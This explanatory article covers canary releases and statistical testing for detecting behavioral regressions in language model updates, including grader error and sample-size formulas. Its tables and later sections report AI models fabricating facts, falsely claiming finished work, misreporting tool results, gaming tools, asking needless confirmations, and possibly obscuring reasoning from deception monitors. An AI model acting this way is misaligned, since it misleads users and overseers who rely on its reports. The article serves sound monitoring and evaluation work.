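# Canary analysis and sequential testing for detecting behavioral regressions in model releases

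## What a canary release of a model is and what it has to decide

In a canary release, the developer serves a new version of a system to a small share of users, keeps everyone else on the old one, compares the two, and then either extends the new version to more users or withdraws it. Software engineers borrowed the name from coal mining, where miners took canaries underground because poisonous gas affects small, fast-breathing birds sooner than it affects people. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run online services, defines the practice as putting a change into only part of a service, for a limited time, and evaluating the result. By this definition, shipping to 1% of users on Monday and to everyone on Friday is not a canary release if nobody compares the versions in between.

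Companies that offer large language models (the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text in reply to a request) can release new models the same way. They hope to catch any behavioral regression, a measurable way in which the new model behaves worse than the one it replaces. For example, the new model may flatter users more, invent more facts, or report a task as finished when it is not. The users or conversations that the new model serves during the staged release form the canary group. Those that the old model serves over the same period, measured in the same way, form the control group.

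Sending a canary only a small share of traffic limits the damage a bad release can do. In Google's example, a faulty release that fails 20% of requests raises the error rate of the whole service by only 1 percentage point when it receives 5% of the traffic. Now suppose a service produces 10 million model responses a day, and the new model gives a harmful answer 12 times in 100,000 responses where the old one did so 6 times. Full release would add 600 harmful answers a day, and a 1% canary would add 6. Those 6 are also all the evidence of the regression that the team gets that day. Most of the difficulty of canary analysis arises because shrinking the canary group reduces the harm to users and the evidence for the test by the same factor.

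### From first exposure to full release or rollback

A new model goes through several checks before its full release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the ones the company used for ChatGPT: evaluations on fixed sets of test prompts, hands-on testing by experienced staff, safety evaluations, and finally a trial with a small number of users. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes another stage, called shadow traffic, just before users are involved. The developer copies live requests to the new model and records its answers without showing them to anyone.

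The next step, first exposure, has no standard size. Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, use 1% of traffic as their example for ordinary software, while *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10% for 24 to 48 hours when a developer changes a model's instructions. Google advises starting with a small stage and watching only for the most obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, then moving to a larger group once that stage passes. A schedule might run from 1% to 5% to 25% and then to everyone.

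At the end of each stage, the team widens the release, holds it to collect more data, or rolls it back, returning users to the earlier model or configuration. Rollback takes time; OpenAI needed around 24 hours to return ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

Even a well-measured regression does not settle whether to release a model, because someone has to weigh the size of the regression against what the new version improves. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the company's safety document showed more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of its measures, though fewer than the August model. OpenAI released the update anyway. A month earlier, it had cancelled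 the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become worse on deception and on going ahead without asking the user for permission, as Pearl reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026).

A canary stage shows how often real users encounter the behavior, which OpenAI's test sets do not. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that it had deliberately made its benchmark conversations difficult and that the error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

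### Why behavior is harder to test than crashes or latency

In ordinary software, a canary release often reveals a fault quickly. A release that fails 20% of requests produces about 20 failures in the first 100, against almost none in the control group, and the server logs each failure with an error code. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reports that Google's automated canary service needs as little as five minutes of data. A language model is slower and more awkward to test, for several reasons.

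A model's outputs vary between runs because it computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random. The same prompt can get a good answer on one request and a bad one on the next. The variation grows when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with outside tools. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) notes that detecting regressions in live agents requires separating them from this variability. One bad transcript therefore shows that a behavior is possible, but it is little evidence of whether the behavior has become more common. User complaints are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes early reports of degraded Claude answers that the company found hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

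The harm is also in the text of the response. A response with a wrong drug dose can arrive on time, in good grammar and without a server error, so someone has to read it. At the volumes involved, a grader does this instead. A grader is a classifier or another language model that labels each response as showing the behavior or not, and the responses it labels as showing the behavior are called flagged outputs. Graders make mistakes, so the number of flagged outputs depends on both the model's behavior and the grader's errors. User ratings are cheaper, but they measure whether people liked the answer. Users who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o seemed to like it, but the company withdrew it within days because it was excessively flattering.

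The worst behaviors are rare, so developers state a behavior rate (how often a defined behavior occurs) per 100,000 responses or conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the limit of its method, which examined about 1.3 million past conversations, as roughly 1 case in 200,000 messages. It adds that a run of a million samples is unlikely to turn up a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing even one case is a little under 10%. A 1% canary with 100,000 responses a day would need ten days to collect a million samples, but teams normally want a canary to finish in minutes or hours. *Canary Release*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, notes this conflict for controlled comparisons, which can take days to reach statistical significance.

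A release may change several things at once, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before each conversation) and the serving code that runs the model. Any of these can alter behavior. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a wave of complaints about its coding tool in spring 2026 to a default setting, a caching bug and a line in the system prompt, none of which involved the weights. Testing each change separately can miss problems that the changes cause together. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update was that changes that each looked beneficial alone may together have caused the flattery. But if the canary group gets all the changes and the control group gets none, the comparison measures only their combined effect.

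Engineers have worked on canary methods for years, but mostly for software that they judge by system or engagement metrics. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) finds little formal work on how those methods apply to models when the incoming data shift during the test.

### Why a doubled count may be chance

Suppose a grader reads 50,000 responses from each group and flags 3 in the control group and 6 in the canary group. The measured rates are 6 and 12 per 100,000, so the new model looks twice as bad.

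Each of these figures estimates an underlying rate and has some sampling error, meaning it would come out differently on another 50,000 responses from the same model. For rare, independent events, the typical size of this error (the standard error) is about the square root of the count. The control count is therefore 3 ± 1.7, and the canary count is 6 ± 2.4. The difference between them is 3, with a standard error of √(3 + 6) = 3, and a gap of one standard error is not unusual.

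There are nine flagged outputs in all. If the two models behave identically and the groups are the same size, each flagged output is equally likely to land in either group, like a coin toss. Of the 512 possible sequences of nine tosses, 130 have six or more heads. So even if nothing had changed, the canary would produce six or more of the nine flagged outputs in about one comparison in four.

| Flagged in canary / control | Chance of a split at least this bad for the canary if the models are equal |
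|---|---|
| 6 / 3 | 25% |
| 7 / 2 | 9% |
| 8 / 1 | 2% |
| 9 / 0 | 0.2% |

A false alarm, or Type I error, happens when the team declares a regression that doesn't exist. The probability of this is the false alarm rate. With nine flagged outputs, a team that rolled back on a split of 6 to 3 would have a false alarm rate of 25%. To stay below the conventional 5%, it would have to require a split of 8 to 1.

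A stricter limit on false alarms makes misses more likely. A miss (Type II error) is a regression that the team does not declare. Power is the probability of detecting a regression of a stated size when it exists, so it equals 1 minus the probability of a miss. Power depends on that size because a tenfold increase is much easier to detect than a doubling. Suppose the new model doubles the rate from 6 to 12 per 100,000. With 50,000 responses in each group and a false alarm limit of 5%, the team would detect the doubling only about 15% of the time.

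With a fixed amount of data, a team can reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. More data reduces both. If the groups were ten times larger, with 30 flagged outputs against 60, chance alone would produce a split that uneven in only about one in a thousand comparisons. Detecting a change in a common failure or an average score takes much less data. On OpenAI's set of mental health conversations, the updated GPT-6 Luna scored 48.68, down from 51.73 for the previous version. Infobae gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new score. If the old score was about as uncertain, the drop is a little over two standard errors of the difference, which chance would rarely produce.

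After a result of 3 against 6, the team can accurately report "no regression detected", but not "no regression". The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.4 to about 12 times the old model's rate. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes the same mistake in medicine. Investigators comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of reaching significance if the difference they cared about was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

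A test that finds no regression is evidence only against regressions it had the power to detect, so a reader needs to know how large a regression it could have found. The result also depends on which evaluations are run. Anthropic's evaluations showed no regression during several weeks of internal testing before the Claude Code prompt change, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

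### The order of work

The steps below are in order because each depends on the one before, and because a team that picks its measures or thresholds after seeing the results can find a regression, or avoid finding one, almost at will.

1. Choose the behaviors to track and define each one precisely enough for a grader to apply. Google suggests ranking the candidate metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most.
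2. Size the test. The team needs the current rate of each behavior, the smallest worsening it wants to catch, and the false alarm rate and power it will accept. From these it can work out how many conversations to grade, and so how large the canary group must be and for how long. In the example above this step would have shown that 50,000 responses per group were too few to find a doubling.
3. Replay past conversations through the new model and measure its responses. No user sees them, so a large and common regression can stop the release at no cost to anyone. OpenAI's forecasts from replay were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is good enough to notice a tenfold increase and too coarse to rule out a small one.
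4. Release to the canary group and compare it with a control group over the same period. Google warns against comparing the new version with last week's figures, because people use a service differently on a weekend than on a working day.
5. Test continuously as the data arrive. Nobody wants to wait two weeks to stop a model that is plainly doing harm. But each extra look at the data is another chance for a false alarm, so the team needs an always-valid test, one whose false alarm rate stays below its limit however often anyone checks and whenever the test stops.
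6. Attribute any difference. The cause may be the weights, the system prompt or the serving code. It may also lie in the traffic mix, the shares of different kinds of users and requests that each model receives.
7. Widen the release or roll it back, following rules that the team wrote down before the canary began.

Steps 4 to 6 repeat at every stage, and the test becomes more sensitive as the release grows. On the service with 10 million responses a day, a 1% canary group produces 100,000 responses daily, so a behavior that occurs once in a million responses would appear about once every ten days. A 25% group produces 2.5 million, and the same behavior would appear two or three times a day, but by then a quarter of the users are exposed to it.

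## Choosing which behaviors to track and labeling them reliably

The comparison of 3 flagged outputs with 6 assumed that the grader's labels were correct. When a harm is rare, the grader's mistakes can outnumber the real cases by more than ten to one. The reliability of a team's counts depends on how it defines the behavior, which unit it counts, and how well it knows its grader's errors.

### From a behavior to a count

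The definition of a tracked behavior has to cover borderline cases before grading begins. "Produces hateful content", for example, doesn't specify whether translating a hateful speech counts. On OpenAI's difficult test prompts, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes the low score to requests to translate disallowed content, which the company's policies permit. A definition that covered translation, quotation and fiction would have prevented this false alarm.

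Many behavior definitions combine a situation with a response. The mental health measure in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for example, checks for disallowed content in conversations where the user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. The team then has to choose whether to calculate the rate over all responses or only over those in the situation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or 10 per 100,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a model handled one in ten of those badly, its behavior rate would be 1 per 100,000 over all responses and 10% within the situation. The overall rate shows how much harm the service does, but a change in the model is easier to see in the rate within the situation, provided the team can find those conversations.

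A behavior's measured rate also depends on whether it is counted per user, message, conversation or claim. OpenAI found signs of suicide risk in about 0.15% of weekly users but 0.05% of messages, under slightly different definitions. The choice of unit can also create or hide a regression. If a new model lengthens the average conversation from five responses to six, the failure rate per conversation rises by about 20% even if each response is as safe as before. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. However, its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims in each one.

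Counting single responses can miss failures that appear late in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, so a model may mention a suicide hotline at first and respond worse many messages later. A random sample of responses contains few from that late in a conversation. For an agent, the whole run is usually the better unit to count, since a run can involve hundreds of tool calls and the harm may only be visible when someone reads them together.

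### The 20 categories OpenAI tracked for GPT-5.4

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the research paper on OpenAI's replay method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, has the most detailed public list of tracked behaviors. They used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as the grader, with a separate prompt for each category, and labeled only the model's final response in each conversation. The first nine rows below cover deception and related misconduct, and the other eleven cover content that OpenAI's policies disallow. The rates come from ChatGPT traffic after GPT-5.4's release in March 2026 and include any grading errors.

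| Category | What the grader looks for | Flagged per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | States something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Says the task is done when it is not | 259.1 |
| Conceals uncertainty | Gives a shaky or partial answer as if it were certain | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misreports what a tool returned, or makes up a result | 206.8 |
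| Calculator hacking | Does arithmetic in the browser tool but acts as if it had run a search | 35.2 |
| Claims real-world experiences | Claims to have done or owned something in the physical world | 34.5 |
| Confirmation hacking | Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 17.6 |
| Claims background work | Says it is working in the background when it is not | 8.3 |
| Evaluation awareness | Writes in its reasoning that it is in a test | 2.2 |
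| Sexual content | Sexual content that policy disallows | 110.2 |
| Harassment | Abuse or threats outside the hate category | 63.4 |
| Hate | Demeaning or violent content about protected groups | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | Encourages harmful dependence on the assistant | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | Complies with requests about violent crime | 15.9 |
| Violence | Disallowed graphic depictions of injury | 13.7 |
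| Sexual content involving minors | Any such content that policy disallows | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | Complies with requests about illegal acts without direct violence | 11.4 |
| Mental health | Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 |
| Extremism | Praises, recruits for or assists extremist causes | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | Gives unsafe help concerning self-harm or suicide | 3.7 |

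The most common categories are forms of dishonesty in ordinary work, which occur dozens of times as often as unsafe answers about self-harm. A canary might therefore detect a change in the rate of fabricated facts within days but never collect enough data to detect a change in unsafe answers about self-harm.

A fixed list of behaviors covers only those someone has thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations, run without such a list, would have caught it before release. The list has no category for flattery, which OpenAI was not measuring when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

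### What ratings, complaints and refusals miss

Teams often track signals that need no grader, such as thumbs-up ratings, user complaints and the share of requests the model refuses. These proxies are easy to collect in large numbers, but each misses an important part of the harm a regression can cause.

Users can rate a harmful answer highly, since a fabricated fact can read well and someone who asked for help with a crime may be pleased to get it. Safety can also change without affecting user preferences. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", part of its work on recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time, and found that users had no meaningful preference in everyday chats between responses with and without them.

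The number of complaints about a problem depends on who chooses to report it as well as how often it occurs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks the platform's rules. Across policies, that share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues note that many people who see harmful content don't report it, and that some were looking for it. One advantage of complaints over a grader is that nobody has to define the problem in advance.

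As a safety metric, refusal rate counts every answer as a failure or every refusal as a success. A model trained to give partial, high-level answers to risky questions refuses less often without doing more harm, and a model that starts refusing harmless medical questions appears safer by this metric. Refusal rate also doesn't measure fabricated facts or false claims of finished work, because these occur when the user's request is acceptable.

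Proxies are therefore best used to flag when people should read transcripts. The team should base the decision to extend or roll back a release on direct labels where it can get them.

### Validating the grader and freezing it

A team validates a grader by comparing its labels with human labels on the same responses. The comparison gives the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful responses it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless responses it passes. Overall accuracy is misleading for rare harms. If 10 responses in 100,000 are harmful, a grader that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

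A grader that makes many errors can also produce a nearly correct overall rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalog. The judge made 24 errors, 8 false positives and 16 misses, which partly canceled, so the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points. The study's labeling form also showed human labelers the judge's verdict, which biases them toward agreeing with it. Labelers should see neither the verdict nor which model wrote the response.

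Human labels are also imperfect. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists rating ChatGPT's responses in serious mental health situations agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Some of a grader's apparent errors in such a category are therefore cases on which specialists differ. Dobi and colleagues take the majority vote of three human labels and launch a measure only when the grader's bias relative to that vote is within a set tolerance. After launch, they keep sending a random subsample to human reviewers.

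Once validated, the grader must stay the same for both models, including its prompt, version and settings. Individual grader models at Pinterest differed in sensitivity by double digits, so its team fixes the grader's version where it can and retests it at every update. If the grader has to change, the release team should regrade both groups. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5 when OpenAI changed its graders and recomputed the test results.

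A seemingly minor setting, such as the output token limit, can break a grader without any error message. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested graders that reason before answering, with a limit of 16 tokens (word fragments) for the whole output. Three models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, returned no valid score in 100 attempts each because their hidden reasoning used all the tokens. Software that treats an empty answer as "safe" by default would then grade every output as safe. The o3 grader also needed about 2.5 times as many tokens on adversarial harmful prompts as on harmless ones, so a tight limit could lose scores on the most important prompts first. This is a single-author preprint, and the limit at which a grader fails will vary, but logging the share of empty answers is an easy precaution.

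### Why false flags swamp a rare harm

Take a behavior with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 responses, and a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. The flagged rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out, is:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The second term is the contribution of false positives. Here is what happens when the real harm doubles:

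| Per 100,000 responses | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 10 | 20 |
| Harmful and flagged | 9 | 18 |
| Harmless but flagged | 100 | 100 |
| All flagged outputs | 109 | 118 |

Harmful outputs are twice as common under the new model, but the flagged rate is just 8% higher because 9 of the old model's 109 flagged outputs are actually harmful and the rest are false flags. The test has to distinguish the new model's 9 extra harmful outputs from random variation in about 100 false flags, so it needs many more conversations.

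If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand will produce about 100 false flags for every 10 harmful responses. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Dobi and colleagues calculate that even at a true rate of 0.1%, ten times higher, the same false positive rate makes about half of all flagged items false. They tune their grader's prompt mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

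OpenAI's graders must be more specific than the one in the example. The flagged rate includes false flags, so a self-harm grader that flags 3.7 responses per 100,000 can wrongly flag at most 3.7 harmless ones. Its specificity on that traffic is therefore at least 99.996%. Its sensitivity is still unknown, because a grader that missed most unsafe answers could produce the same low rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader for agents that carry out transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. In one case it flagged nothing, and a flagged rate of zero from such a grader puts no upper limit on the true rate.

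### Recovering the true rate

The cheapest remedy is a second, stricter grader that reads only the flagged outputs. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. The old model's 109 flagged outputs shrink to about 13, of which 8 are real, and the new model's 118 shrink to about 21. The doubling in real cases now appears as a 62% rise instead of 8%, and the second grader, which costs more to run, has read only about one response in a thousand. This assumes that the second grader doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The second grader also can't recover harmful responses that the first one passed, so the first should be the more sensitive of the two.

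Human reviewers can find some of those missed cases, but not by reading at random, because only one of the 99,891 responses that the grader passed in the example is harmful. A stratified sample divides the responses by the grader's score and takes more from the suspicious groups. If reviewers read every flagged response and one in 20 borderline responses, each harmful borderline response they find counts as 20 when they estimate the total. Dobi and colleagues similarly weight their samples by a separate risk score and correct for the weighting afterwards. In production, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times.

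Weighting the sample too heavily toward high-scoring items widens the confidence interval. In their simulation, sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times wider than proportional sampling, because a few low-scoring items then represented a very large number of others.

Another approach is to work backwards from the flagged rate, using the known error rates. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for screening tests:

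true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The false positive rate is 1 minus specificity. With 109 responses flagged per 100,000, the corrected rate is (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 10 per 100,000. But this result depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity is 99.91% instead of 99.90%, the same flagged rate implies 21 harmful responses per 100,000. If it is 99.89%, the result is about −1. Negative rates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity from only 3 labels on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates there were negative.

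*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to allocate human labels that narrows it. For a rare harm, almost all the labels have to go to harmless responses. A hundred known harmful responses are enough to estimate the grader's sensitivity to within about 3 percentage points, an error that shifts the corrected rate by only 0.3 per 100,000. Estimating the false positive rate to within 5 per 100,000 would take about 400,000 labels. Reviewers who read that many random responses would find about 40 harmful ones and would have a better estimate without the grader. The correction is practical only when false positives are already rare, for instance after adding a second grader.

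Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels instead. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labeled sample with predictions on a large unlabeled one. The estimate is:

human rate on the small sample + λ × (grader's rate on the large sample − grader's rate on the small sample)

Suppose reviewers find a false claim of finished work in 5.0% of 1,000 responses. The grader flags 7.0% of those responses and 7.6% of another 100,000, so the smaller sample seems to contain slightly too few false claims. With λ = 1, the estimate rises by the 0.6-point difference, to 5.6%. The grader's tendency to flag too much affects both of its rates, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the estimate's uncertainty, and λ falls toward zero when the grader is poor.

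That makes the method safe, but weak for rare harms. A formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a best λ of about 0.08 for the worked example, close to the share of flagged outputs that are actually harmful. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on the human labels, and 1,000 labeled responses would probably include no harmful ones. Adding the second grader raises the best λ to about 0.6. Most versions of the method also assume that the team chooses responses to label without regard to earlier results, which may not be true when it is reacting to a live canary.

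### When the new model changes the grader's mistakes

A canary is meant to estimate the difference between two models' rates more than either rate. If the grader has the same error rates on both models, the 100 false flags in each count cancel. The difference between 118 and 109 flags is 9, and dividing by 0.899 (sensitivity minus the false positive rate) gives the true increase of 10.

The cancellation fails if the new model's writing style changes the grader's false positive rate. Suppose the new model is no more harmful than the old one but often restates a dangerous request before declining it. If that raises the false positive rate from 0.100% to 0.109%, the flagged rate rises to 118 per 100,000, the same as if harm had doubled. A style that lowers the false positive rate to 0.091% would hide a real doubling. A larger sample does not reduce this bias.

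Answer length can affect scores enough to reverse a comparison between two models. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, longer answers tend to earn more points, so OpenAI began adjusting scores for length. Before adjustment, GPT-5.2 scored 60.7 and GPT-5.1 scored 64.2, an apparent regression. GPT-5.2's answers were much shorter, however, averaging 2,645 characters against 4,222 for GPT-5.1. After adjustment, GPT-5.2 scored 56.8 and GPT-5.1 scored 50.9.

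Fiedler showed, on questions with known answers, that grader errors can reverse a comparison between two models. Two language models graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one grader's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Both graders were much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model got the direction right but overstated the gap at about 15 points. The models were unrelated and the graders were poor, so the distortion should usually be smaller between successive versions of one model, but a canary also has to detect much smaller differences.

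To check whether the extra flags are real, people can review the same proportion of flagged outputs from each group without knowing which model wrote them. In the example, they would confirm either 9 and 9 per 100,000 or 9 and 18. They also need to review a stratified sample of the responses the grader passed, to see whether it misses harmful responses from the new model. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with confidence intervals.

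Teams should check for labeling errors when the result is good as well. OpenAI also found a possible rise in fabricated facts with GPT-5.5, and suspected that its process for removing personal details from conversations was causing false positives that might affect the two models differently. That explanation may well be right, and the company planned to investigate. But a team that checks only bad results will dismiss some real regressions and accept some false improvements.

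### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Some behaviors are hard to recognize from the answer alone. OpenAI's list defines a fabricated fact as one that the model presents as true although its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, indicates otherwise. Williams and colleagues gave graders the full reasoning for all their misconduct categories. In a test on public conversations from the WildChat dataset, forecasts differed from the live rates by an average factor of 2.5 when graders saw the reasoning and 3.1 when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Williams and colleagues expect the importance of the reasoning to vary by category.

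Monitors that read a model's reasoning still produce false positives. AEI, a US think tank, cites figures from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card for a monitor that looks for deceptive reasoning. It caught 84% of deceptive cases, and 81% of its flags were correct. The 81% depends on how common deception was in the test data. If 5% of those responses were deceptive, the monitor wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest ones. With the same error rates on traffic where 0.2% of responses are deceptive, only about 14% of its flags would be correct.

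The larger risk for a canary is that the new model reasons differently. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write less legible reasoning, skip important steps or learn to obscure their intent. Any of these would lower the flagged rate for fabricated facts while users received just as many false statements. A team can grade both groups twice, once with the reasoning and once with only the answer and the tool records. If the flagged rate falls only when graders see the reasoning, people need to check the new model's answers against outside sources before counting the drop as an improvement.

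## How many conversations it takes to see a rare harm

Before the release starts, the team has to calculate how many conversations it needs to detect the smallest increase it cares about. The calculations below assume that each conversation contributes one graded response, as in OpenAI's data, and that conversations are independent. When users hold many similar conversations, those conversations aren't independent, and the team needs more of them.

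### The formula

Suppose the old model shows a behavior at rate p and the new one at rate k × p, and each group has n conversations. A perfect grader then flags about np outputs in the control group and knp in the canary group. The average difference is (k − 1)np. By the square-root rule used earlier to compare 3 flagged outputs with 6, the standard error of this difference is √(np + knp), or √((1 + k)np).

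A one-sided test looks only for a worsening. To hold its false alarm rate at 5%, the team declares a regression only when the difference exceeds 1.64 standard errors, because chance alone passes that line one time in twenty. If the true difference sat exactly on the line, the test would miss it half the time. For 80% power the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or about 2.49 in all:

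(k − 1)np = 2.49 × √((1 + k)np)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of conversations each group needs:

n = 6.2 (1 + k) / ((k − 1)² p)

The same formula in terms of the two rates is n = 6.2 × (old rate + new rate) / (new rate − old rate)².

| Increase (k) | Flagged outputs expected, control / canary | Old rate 100 per 100,000 | Old rate 10 per 100,000 | Old rate 1 per 100,000 |
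|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,300 / 1,430 | 1.3 million | 13 million | 130 million |
| 1.5 | 62 / 93 | 62,000 | 620,000 | 6.2 million |
| 2 | 19 / 37 | 18,600 | 186,000 | 1.9 million |
| 10 | 0.8 / 8.4 | 840 | 8,400 | 84,000 |

The second column doesn't depend on the old rate. Detecting a doubling takes about 19 flagged outputs in the control group and 37 in the canary group, but collecting them takes more conversations when the harm is rarer. Detecting the doubling from 6 to 12 per 100,000 in the earlier example would take about 310,000 conversations per group, six times the 50,000 in that example.

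The size of the increase matters more than the rate. Catching a 10% rise takes 70 times as much data as catching a doubling. For k = 10, the formula gives a slightly low sample size, because the normal approximation behind the 1.64 and 0.84 is poor when fewer than one case is expected in the control group. An exact binomial test would have about 75% power with 8,400 conversations and would need roughly 9,300 to reach 80%.

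Stricter error limits require more conversations. With a 1% false alarm rate and 90% power, the 6.2 becomes 13. Tracking many behaviors also requires more conversations. If a team tests 20 unrelated categories at a 5% false alarm rate each and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests brings that chance under 5% but raises the 6.2 to about 13.

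A control group can be much larger than the canary group, since most users are still on the old model. But to detect a doubling from 10 per 100,000, the canary group still needs about 90,000 conversations even with an unlimited control group, down from 186,000, because its own count remains uncertain.

### What OpenAI's production rates imply

To use the formula, a team needs a realistic old rate and a realistic increase. Williams and colleagues published both for several successive GPT-5 models. The table shows what it would have taken to detect in a canary each change they measured in ChatGPT traffic between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The last column uses the earlier example of a service where a 1% canary yields 100,000 responses a day.

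| Category | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 | Conversations per group | Days at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 39.0 | 78,000 | 0.8 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 4.6 | 230,000 | 2.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 | 270,000 | 2.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 12.3 | 460,000 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | 1.35 million | 14 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 13.7 | 2.9 million | 29 |

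A canary would have caught the rise in hate content within a day. Harassment is much more common, but it rose by only an eighth, and detecting that would have taken two weeks.

Self-harm content fell from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000 between the two models. If the next model raised it by half, to about 5.6, each group would need 1.7 million conversations. Collecting them takes 17 days at 1% of traffic, or more than five weeks with the stricter limit for 20 categories. A team that cares about self-harm has to run a larger canary, accept detecting only larger increases, or find a way to concentrate the evidence.

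Changes between releases are often large enough to detect. Williams and colleagues compared nine categories of disallowed content across three model updates, and in 13 of the 27 comparisons the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Hate content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.1, fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. Given these results, it is reasonable to plan for a factor of 1.5 or 2, though a test designed that way would miss about half of the changes.

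The old rates are uncertain too. The GPT-5.2 figures come from about 200,000 conversations, so its extremism rate of 0.8 per 100,000 represents one or two flagged outputs. Its self-harm rate represents about ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2.4 to 9.2 per 100,000. Detecting a 50% rise would then take between 670,000 and 2.6 million conversations per group. A team that already has months of traffic from the old model can measure the old rate more precisely before the canary begins, just by grading more of that traffic.

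### What grader errors do to the numbers

These calculations treat flagged outputs as real cases. With the imperfect grader in the previous section, a doubling from 10 to 20 per 100,000 raised the flagged rate only from 109 to 118. Putting the flagged rates into the formula gives:

n = 6.2 × (0.00109 + 0.00118) / (0.00009)² ≈ 1.7 million

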